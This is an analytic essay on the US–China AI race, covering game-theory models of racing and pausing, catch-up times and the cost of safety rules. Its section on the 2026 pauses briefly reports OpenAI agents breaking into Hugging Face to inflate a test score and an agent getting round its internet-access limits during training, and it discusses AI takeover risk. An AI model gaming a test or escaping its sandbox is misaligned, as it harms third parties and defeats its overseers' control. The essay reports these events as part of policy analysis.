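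American companies also share advantages that Chinese ones lack. They can buy the best chips, raise money from the same investors and hire one another's staff. These advantages help American companies catch up with one another and keep Chinese companies behind them. If these advantages disappeared, for example because China could buy or make enough good chips, a Chinese company might also take the lead at times.

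The economist Kenneth Rogoff thinks China has already shown it can keep up. In *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, he writes that the United States has repeatedly seemed to pull ahead, only for China to close the gap quickly. That overstates China's progress, because its lag has averaged six or seven months since 2023 and neither country has been able to change it very much.

### The four-year nuclear monopoly

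Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) points out that victories in earlier races, such as those for nuclear weapons and space, did not last long or mean much. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, with help from spies in the American programme. That four-year monopoly was seven or eight times as long as China's present lag in AI, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin.

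The comparison has limits. The United States had few bombs in those years, and owning a bomb didn't speed up research on the next one the way AI may speed up AI research. The Soviet Union also didn't have to match the American arsenal. It needed only enough bombs to deter an attack, while an AI model that is six months out of date may not provide the same deterrence.

China has nuclear weapons, so an AI could dominate it only by making those weapons useless. Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. If he is right, China could come second in AI without being dominated. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would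 not have this protection.

### What the game-theory models assume

Several researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to work out whether countries would race. They reach different answers mainly because they assign different values to winning, losing and disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build a very powerful AI. Each team decides how careful to be. Care slows a team down, but a careless winner may cause a disaster. Teams take more risks the more they hate the idea of a rival winning. They also take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that taking less care would put it in front. The pessimistic result depends on teams seeing a disaster as no worse than losing to a hated rival, which makes them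 willing to accept a lot of danger to avoid losing.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, consider two countries that each choose a normal pace or a hurried one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gains A and the other gains B. If only one country hurries, the other still has a chance x of coming first. If either hurries, both pay a cost c for the danger. Hurrying while the rival doesn't is worthwhile if

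(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The left side is then 2. The table gives the payoff to each country for a small danger and a larger one:

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go at a normal pace | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| One hurries, the other doesn't | 7 and 3 | 5 and 1 |
| Both hurry | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 |

When c is 1, each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. When c is 3, each country does best by matching the pace it expects from its rival. If the rival hurries, for example, hurrying gives it 3 instead of 1. Both countries now prefer that they both keep a normal pace, but each needs a reason to trust that the other will.

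The value of coming second matters as much as the danger. If B were 8 instead of 2, because followers could copy AGI and use it well, the left side of the formula would fall to 0.5. Even the small danger would then end the prisoner's dilemma. In this model, the case for letting others move first is that B is close to A, or higher. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage to coming second would change their results.

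Their assumption that the cost c is the same whether one country hurries or both do may also make racing look better than it is. It means that a country adds no danger by joining a race that has already begun. If the second country's haste raised the cost in the right-hand column by more than 2, holding back would be better even against a rival that hurried.

Roussel and colleagues ask when a country would choose to pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a country that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, which can be many times worse than losing. In a simplified version, a safe victory is worth 1, a country that races wins unless there is a catastrophe, and a country that pauses loses safely. If losing is worth nothing, racing is better until a catastrophe is about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is worth 0.3, the threshold drops to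 about 3.7.

Anyone who thinks that a catastrophe could mean human extinction will put its harm far above either threshold. But the result depends just as much on the assumed 15 percent risk. With a 1 percent risk, the first threshold would be 99. Roussel and colleagues base their figure on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. That makes 15 percent a defensible guess, but politicians may think the risk is much lower. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

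Another of the model's outcomes should worry a leading country. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees its only chance to win. Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the two countries are almost level.

### The Manhattan Trap

If superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, that advantage may make trying to get it first extremely dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would bring such an advantage and that governments understand this, then consider what a rival would do.

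A government would have good reason to stop a rival from finishing a superintelligence if it expected the system to make its own nuclear weapons useless. It could attack data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional weapons, and hope that the war stayed small. Katzke and Futerman think the leading country could avoid an attack only if its rival didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or still expected to win. The last condition is a problem for people who want America to have a long lead, since China would have less reason to attack while the race was close.

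Even if the winner avoided a war, it would still have to control what it had built. A system able to defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too, and the fast progress that makes a lead decisive also leaves little time for testing. If the system did obey, whoever gave it orders would have enormous power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion and add that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a country that races can help create the threat it fears.

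The best reply is that these arguments don't settle what a country should do if its rival is going to race anyway. A country that held back alone would still be exposed to uncontrolled AI, and also to the possibility that its rival's AI worked perfectly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they don't think China is certain to. They also set out an argument that delay might improve safety less than it seems to, because researchers may need very capable systems to learn how to control them.

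Katzke and Futerman would rely on inspection to assure each country that the other was holding back, and they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That expectation looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies that hope to build superintelligence use the same data centres to train and run the models they sell to customers.

They oppose a race to superintelligence, but not a general technological advantage over China. If AI improves gradually, a lead is less frightening to rivals and less valuable to the country that holds it, and a country can pursue one without expecting either domination or war.

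### What to watch for

AI's effect on research productivity is probably the most useful thing to measure. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If each point on Epoch AI's index began to raise research productivity by well over 15 percent, a lasting lead would become much more plausible. If the figure stayed near 9 percent while AI took over more of the work, bottlenecks would be the likely reason.

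A second sign would be one company staying in first place for a year, instead of about seven weeks, while its competitors spent as much as it did. For countries, the time lag is a better sign than the gap in capability, which can widen just because both countries speed up. If the lag kept growing while China's supply of compute also grew, that would suggest Chinese companies could no longer follow.

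China's choices would help answer Sullivan and Feldman's third question. If Chinese companies moved most of their scarce chips from serving customers to training ever larger models, it would be harder to believe that China was content to follow.

The military question is the hardest to settle, because a country that learned to track every enemy submarine would keep it secret. A company's runaway lead might also not become obvious until its rivals had little time to respond. The research figures should change before then, but only the companies have them.

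## How long a leader could slow down before being overtaken

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of the few people who can see those figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, to get a higher score. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

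Amodei proposes pacing, in which companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what its competitors decide. Next, companies in democracies would agree to limit the speed of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

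He also warns, in a passage Qian quotes, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

If China's speed doesn't depend on America's, a US with a six-month lead could stop for six months, run at half speed for a year, or run at three-quarters speed for two years before China caught up. In each case, American models would reach a given level at most six months later than they otherwise would, much less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

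### A follower that slows down when the leader stops

China's speed probably depends on America's, because Chinese developers learn from American models. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models the effect of this dependence in *Agreements Have a Clock*. He measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field, so his model covers a future period of very fast progress. The leader starts at 0 and the follower is six months behind, a gap of 0.0585 on this scale.

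The follower advances through its own research and through spillover, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month:

follower's progress per month = own research + 0.106 × gap

At the start, own research adds about 0.0014 a month and spillover adds 0.106 × 0.0585, or 0.0062. Spillover therefore supplies 81 percent of the follower's speed. If the leader stopped and the follower kept going at 0.0076 a month, it would draw level in under eight months. But spillover fades as the gap closes. Gan's equation gives roughly this course:

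| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Own research per month | Spillover per month | Follower's total speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0585 | 0.0014 | 0.0062 | 0.0076 |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | 0.0046 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0 | 0.0032 |

The follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. It closes about 60 percent of the gap in the first six months but needs another six for the rest, even though growing compute and better models speed up its own research.

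These numbers are unmeasured inputs to a scenario. Gan took the lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, then chose values for spillover and China's own research that would produce both. So the model can't confirm that the US could stop for a year. It only shows that, for this to be possible, China would have to get about four-fifths of its progress from following the US.

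### Which inputs matter most

In a simpler version where own research stays constant, the whole question comes down to one ratio. If u is the follower's initial spillover divided by its own research, then

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With almost no spillover, the catch-up time is about equal to the lag, which is Amodei's rule. If half the follower's speed comes from spillover, u is 1 and the catch-up time is 1.4 times the lag. If four-fifths of it comes from spillover, u is 4 and the catch-up time is twice the lag.

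Gan also varied the mix in the full model. He kept the lag at six months and, in all but the last row, the follower's initial speed the same, so less spillover means more research of its own:

| Share of follower's initial speed from spillover | Its own research speed, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
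| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None, with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

There is some independent evidence that spillover is large. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that America's compute advantage alone should put it about 13 months ahead of China, and that distillation lets China recover about half of that lead. This suggests that China would fall well behind if it had nobody to follow, though the estimate measures something different from Gan's 81 percent and depends heavily on DeepSeek's experiments with its own models.

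Gan's main case sets the follower's research speed too low, at 0.13 of the leader's. He assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so the leader could match that follower with 1.7 percent of its own compute. China has more than that. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's advantage in compute at 9 to 1, and the institute's figure for the leading laboratories is 16 to 1. Under Gan's assumption, those ratios would make Chinese research a third or a quarter as fast as American research, and China would catch up in roughly nine months. Parrack also estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which would shorten the catch-up time to about seven months.

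On these assumptions, a leader six months ahead could stop completely for between seven months and a year before being overtaken, so Amodei's rule is too strict, but not by much.

The United States could lengthen the catch-up time by reducing either the spillover China receives or the speed of China's own research. In Gan's main case, halving spillover adds 2.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Less spillover helps here because nothing replaces it, whereas in the table the follower's own research made up the difference. Small cuts to either work about equally well, with a 10 percent cut adding a little over two weeks.

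### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows sharply but keeps advancing can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. Once the follower has almost caught up, it has almost nothing left to copy and can advance only as fast as its own research allows. The leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least that fast.

In Gan's main case, the leader normally spends half its compute on research. It could cut that to 0.86 percent and never fall behind, but at 0.5 percent the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. Again, the threshold is so low because the follower is weak. If China had a ninth of America's compute and spent half of it on research, America would need to spend between 5 and 6 percent of its own to stay ahead. That would still leave over 90 percent for safety research and customers.

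Parrack reaches a similar conclusion and argues that America's real advantage is its compute, not its few months' lead in models. ChinaTalk also expects that limiting the compute American companies use for research would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. If American companies instead kept developing models but held each one back for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk thinks the true American lead might then stay the same or grow.

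But a leader close to the minimum has almost no time to react to a surprise. If the follower found a better training method or stole the leader's weights, it could take the lead within weeks. With 5 percent of compute on research and 25 percent on safety, Gan's leader always keeps a catch-up time of at least four and a half months, which seems a more sensible margin.

### When pacing at home makes the world less safe

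Staying ahead is only part of the purpose of pacing, so Gan also estimates the chance that either country loses control of its AI or causes a comparable catastrophe. He starts from figures in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which supposes, purely as an example, that racing at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of an AI takeover. The percentages below are therefore useful only for comparing policies. He assumes throughout that the follower keeps racing and that its safety knowledge grows at half the leader's normal rate.

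| What the leader does | Global risk if danger ends when the first country finishes | Global risk if danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Stops for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Spends 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models to help with AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps its own monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

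The last two policies make the leader's own development safer but raise the global risk in the first column. Both slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable. The follower then catches up, and for some months there are two very dangerous projects instead of one. Under the risk ceiling, the follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

This challenges the AI Futures Project's view that a risk ceiling is the best long-term policy. The project argues that a slowdown is most valuable late, when the danger is greatest and AI can help with safety research. But it would loosen the ceiling if China sped up, and Gan doesn't test a ceiling that changes in this way.

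The awkward result also depends on the first column's assumption that whichever country finishes first somehow ends the danger from the other, for example by stopping its project. Without that assumption, neither policy raises the global risk, but a 12-month stop hardly lowers it either. Making the follower safer then helps most. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a 12-month stop would fall from 94 to 47 percent. That is a good reason for American companies to publish safety research even if they keep everything else secret.

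### How large a lead is enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that America should first tighten export controls and stop distillation, and that it would then be more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she saw implied that a bigger lead is always better. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

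There is reason to worry about slowing down. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that America was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". The same could be said of a two-year lead, which a month's delay would also shorten by a month. One way to widen the lead is to use AI to speed up AI research, which is what Amodei wants to slow.

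A threshold isn't especially hard to work out, though. Suppose a government wanted to be able to stop for a year. By Gan's simpler formula, it would need a lead of about six months if the follower got four-fifths of its speed from spillover, nearly nine months if it got half, and 12 months if it got none. The present American lead is at the low end of that range. For a two-year stop, the range would be 12 to 24 months, the same as the lead Anthropic hopes for by 2028. There is no commitment, however, to begin pacing once the lead reaches a stated size.

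America also doesn't have to widen its lead before it slows down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants chip restrictions and protection against distillation as well as pacing. Those measures hold China back without requiring American companies to hurry.

The bloggers tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, that people should ask how large the gap would be if America slowed. They are right that today's lag doesn't show this. But their question leaves Qian's problem unsolved, because somebody would still have to decide how small a gap America could accept. She attributes the fear of losing to China more to psychology than to test scores. If she is right, better estimates will persuade fewer people than a threshold politicians have agreed to in advance.

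### What the pauses of 2026 show

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios reported in August that OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

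On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, according to the Press Trust of India. It set no end date and said it would resume when confident in its new safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, Reuters reported. Anthropic described a narrower pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

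Late in the year, China was still an estimated six to seven months behind the US, about the same as its average since 2023, so the pauses don't appear to have ended the US lead.

The known pauses are weak evidence that a leader can safely slow down. They lasted weeks, while estimates of the lag differ by months. Each company stopped only part of its work, and another American company could have taken the lead. Analysts also date models by their public release, so a training run delayed in August might not affect estimates of the lag until the following year.

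The lag is also a poor way to detect a pause. Suppose America stops on 1 January and China keeps advancing six months behind. On 1 April, China reaches the level that America reached on 1 October. The lag is still six months, although China has made up half the distance. It stays at six months until 1 July, when China draws level and the lag drops to zero. The gap in scores would show the change earlier. But Epoch AI's 8-point figure dates from before the pauses, and Artificial Analysis revised its index during the year.

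Parrack instead concludes from the same events that a steadier pace might not have slowed OpenAI down overall, if it had avoided the setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has had to warn more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. The argument is plausible, but nobody knows how many of the accidents a slower OpenAI would have had.

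Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its own promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for developing dangerous models, used to commit it to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under a new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei later applied much the same condition to countries.

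The condition is harder for a company to meet, because the lead changes so often that Anthropic would seldom be far enough ahead for its written policy to require a pause. Anthropic did stop some work in August anyway, so it can hold back even when the policy doesn't require it. An agreement among companies, Amodei's second step, wouldn't depend on who was ahead, but he admits that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help.

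### Why a mutual pause would hold only for a time

If China paused too, the American lead wouldn't shrink, and the pause could last longer than the catch-up time. Each country would still be tempted to cheat. In Gan's model, a mutual pause gets harder to sustain each month because both countries keep adding compute. A country that started cheating in the second year would have more chips than one that started on the first day, so it would catch up faster.

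Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and starts racing again. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery in time, p, satisfies

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

so p must be at least 32 percent. The faster a cheat could draw level, the more intensive the monitoring has to be to reach that figure. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing.

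| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to draw level | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain from pausing, per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost passes the gain at month 18.9, and after that the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

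Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the exact date means little. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the pause could never start. The date would move earlier, to month 10.9, if American research were delayed two months in restarting, or if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. It would move later, to month 25.5, if both countries also agreed to do the same safety research.

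The follower's strength matters at least as much. If the follower had 0.27 of the leader's research speed, close to what the 16-to-1 compute estimate implies, the pause would hold only until month 8. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause. On Gan's numbers, that would need far cheaper monitoring, or a treaty that also stopped both countries from adding compute, because growing compute makes cheating faster.

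In the model, a 32 percent chance of discovery makes cheating too risky to be worthwhile, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments both turned down Amodei's proposal. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump argued the United States must not lose its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that China's progress is the problem.

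After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue, due to begin in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

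Chinese opinion on the danger may be shifting. That same week an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The article, which some readers took as the journal's own view, didn't call for a slowdown. Two weeks later Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

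Joint guardrails fall far short of letting a rival inspect one's data centres, which a mutual pause would probably require. IFP recommends that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification methods now, along with shared guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Neither government would have to agree to a pause first, and in Gan's model, cheaper monitoring is one of the few things that would make a later pause last longer.

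## Whether safety rules weaken a country's position

The US can regulate American AI companies without China's agreement. Opponents of regulation object that such rules would bind American developers while Chinese developers continued their work.

In its strongest form, the argument against safety rules is that required testing, documentation and reporting take money and engineers' time that could have gone into better models. Much of the cost is fixed, so a firm of ten people may pay almost as much as a firm of ten thousand. Investors then put their money elsewhere. If many states write their own laws, a company has to satisfy all of them, while its Chinese rival answers to one government that wants it to succeed. The damage is also easy to miss because nobody counts the firms that the rules kept from starting.

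Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, makes most of this case and uses Europe as a warning. Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress does the same, writing for CEPA in 2023 that the United States could squander its lead by copying European rules. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), makes the companies' case against the patchwork of state laws. His trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports Schruers's example of how online safety laws can conflict. Some require a website to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information it would need to do so.

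### How companies have used the China argument

American technology companies were warning that regulation would help China well before anyone proposed to regulate frontier models. Transformer traces the argument to Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony, which followed a scandal over Facebook users' data. He said restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. *Regulate or Compete?*, from Navigating AI Risks, notes that the trade group CCIA used a similar argument in 2021 against bills to curb the power of large technology companies.

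In 2024, companies began using competition with China as an argument against safety rules. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it. The next year, the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive warned against a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain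 global AI superiority".

Companies have now used this argument in debates about privacy, competition, copyright and safety, which suggests that some of them use it whatever the proposal is. That is a reason to check the argument, but it could be correct even if it is convenient for them. Transformer also has a position in this debate. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, works on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic.

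### Different rules have different costs

People on both sides talk about "regulation" as one thing, but safety rules use up different resources:

| Kind of rule | What a developer has to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting | Test for dangerous abilities, publish a safety policy, report accidents | Staff and some compute |
| Outside audits | Let independent experts check its work | Fees, and delay if auditors are scarce |
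| Licences and waiting periods | Get approval, or wait a set time, before release | Time |
| Liability | Pay for harm its models cause | Unpredictable, since it depends on accidents and courts |
| Limits on development | Stay below a set size or speed | Capability itself |

American safety laws so far belong mostly to the first row. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must publish a safety policy, assess catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes much the same requirements from 1 January 2027, but with 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

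An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. It applies to thousands of ordinary employers, while SB 53 covers only a handful of AI companies.

The EU's AI Act regulates both general-purpose models and particular uses of AI. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and summarise their training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must also test for serious risks, secure the model and report incidents. European firms complain most about a separate set of rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as marking exams or screening job applicants.

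The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, covers third-party audits and incident reporting, and applies only above 10^26 operations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants liability rules and government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

### Turning a cost into days

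Scott Alexander, who sympathises with the AI safety movement, estimates the cost of safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already test models for dangerous abilities, spend $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He allows $25 million for a company like OpenAI to do the same work at higher salaries. He expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that cost. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent in total. Audits and a system for verifying where chips are might add another 1 percent.

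A percentage doesn't show whether a country would lose its lead, so it helps to convert it into time. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites Epoch AI's finding that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If a rule takes away a share of that compute, the developer reaches each level later by

delay in days = 365 × ln(1 / (1 − share lost)) / ln(yearly growth)

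With fivefold growth, the delays are short:

| Compute lost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 5 hours |
| 1% | about 2 days |
| 10% | about 24 days |
| 25% | about 65 days |

With fourfold growth, losing 1 percent of compute still sets a developer back less than three days. The delay also doesn't grow from year to year. A developer that always has 1 percent less compute stays two days behind where it would have been, provided its compute keeps growing at the same rate. America's lead over China is about 200 days, so Alexander's 1 percent would use up about a hundredth of it, and a 10 percent loss about an eighth.

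Alexander's figure for GPT-6 looks far too high for a single training run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) uses Epoch AI's cost estimates to project that the largest runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Testing that costs $25 million would be 2.5 percent of a $1 billion run, or nearly six days. If complexity and delay made the total ten times as large, it would be 25 percent, or more than two months, and his conclusion would be hard to defend.

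I think that second calculation is too harsh.

The laboratory staff gave Alexander a share of training costs rather than a dollar amount, and a $1 billion run is only part of the cost of a model. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 put final runs at only about a tenth of research compute. If that ratio still holds, a programme with a $1 billion final run costs $10 billion in total. Even $250 million of safety costs would then be 2.5 percent of the total, or about six days. Companies also do many of these tests already, so the law adds less than the full cost.

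The Future Society, an institute that favours strict rules, reached a lower figure in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by adding up the costs of complying with the toughest version of the EU's model rules then under negotiation. It assumed a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, outside evaluators and new paperwork. The total was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1.34 percent of the investment in it, and €1.4 million for one a hundred times larger, or 0.07 percent. These percentages understate the burden, because the institute counted the full price of the chips in each model's investment, even though a company can reuse them. But the pattern supports one part of the industry's case, that the burden is proportionally heavier for smaller projects. California and New York deal with this by exempting smaller developers.

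A mandatory 60-day wait can delay a release by up to 60 days, nearly a third of the American lead, whatever the developer's budget. The loss may be smaller, because the company can use the time to run its own tests and keep training its next model. Chinese developers would also have to wait longer for a model to copy. Even so, someone worried about China should object much more to a slow licensing office than to a duty to publish a safety policy.

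Chip policy can matter more than safety rules. Alexander cites IFP calculations that freely selling advanced chips to China would cut America's advantage in new compute from at least 10 to 1 to about 2 to 1. A fivefold change equals a year's growth in training compute, compared with two days' growth for the safety rules he considers.

### Rules for the people who use AI

Alexander is more worried about laws on using AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI in important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, and to let people appeal the decisions. He expected some of them to avoid AI altogether. Having more compute than China would not make up for that, particularly if China's plan is to win on adoption.

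Colorado never learned whether he was right, because it replaced the act before the main duties took effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state made the change in May 2026, adopting a law based mainly on notifying people.

The argument against a patchwork of state laws is strongest for small firms. A large AI company can write one safety policy that satisfies both California and New York, but a small firm selling hiring software in 30 states may need a lawyer just to learn which rules apply. Still, the count of 131 state laws exaggerates the problem. Stimson Center's *AI Regulation* mentions a New Hampshire law against deepfake fraud and Hawaii's funding for a wildfire forecasting system, neither of which puts much burden on an honest developer.

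CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which CCIA assumed rather than measured.

Congress has been reluctant to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 proposed three years instead, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In November one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed to let stricter state laws survive. This would protect people in those states, but companies would still face many differing state rules.

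### Where the European figures come from

Brookings cites three figures as a warning from Europe: the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), cut profits by 8 percent; complying with the AI Act costs €400,000 per company; and the act will reduce AI investment in Europe by 20 percent over five years. All three figures come from real research, but each is somewhat misleading as stated.

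A 2022 working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente compared companies in 61 countries before and after the EU began enforcing the GDPR in May 2018. It measured each company's exposure by the share of its industry's output that went to the EU. Their VoxEU summary, *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, reports that profits fell by 8 percent and sales by 2 percent on average. Profits at small information-technology firms fell by about twice the average, while the largest technology companies showed no significant effect.

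The published version, Frey and Presidente's *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024), reports only a 2.1 percent fall in technology firms' profits and no fall in sales. The effect tapered off a year after enforcement began, and Frey and Presidente don't necessarily regard it as causal. They dropped EU companies from the sample to avoid confusing the GDPR with other changes in the European economy, so their result can't show that the GDPR made European firms fall behind American ones. Amazon's *GDPR's economic footprint* nevertheless repeats the 8 percent figure.

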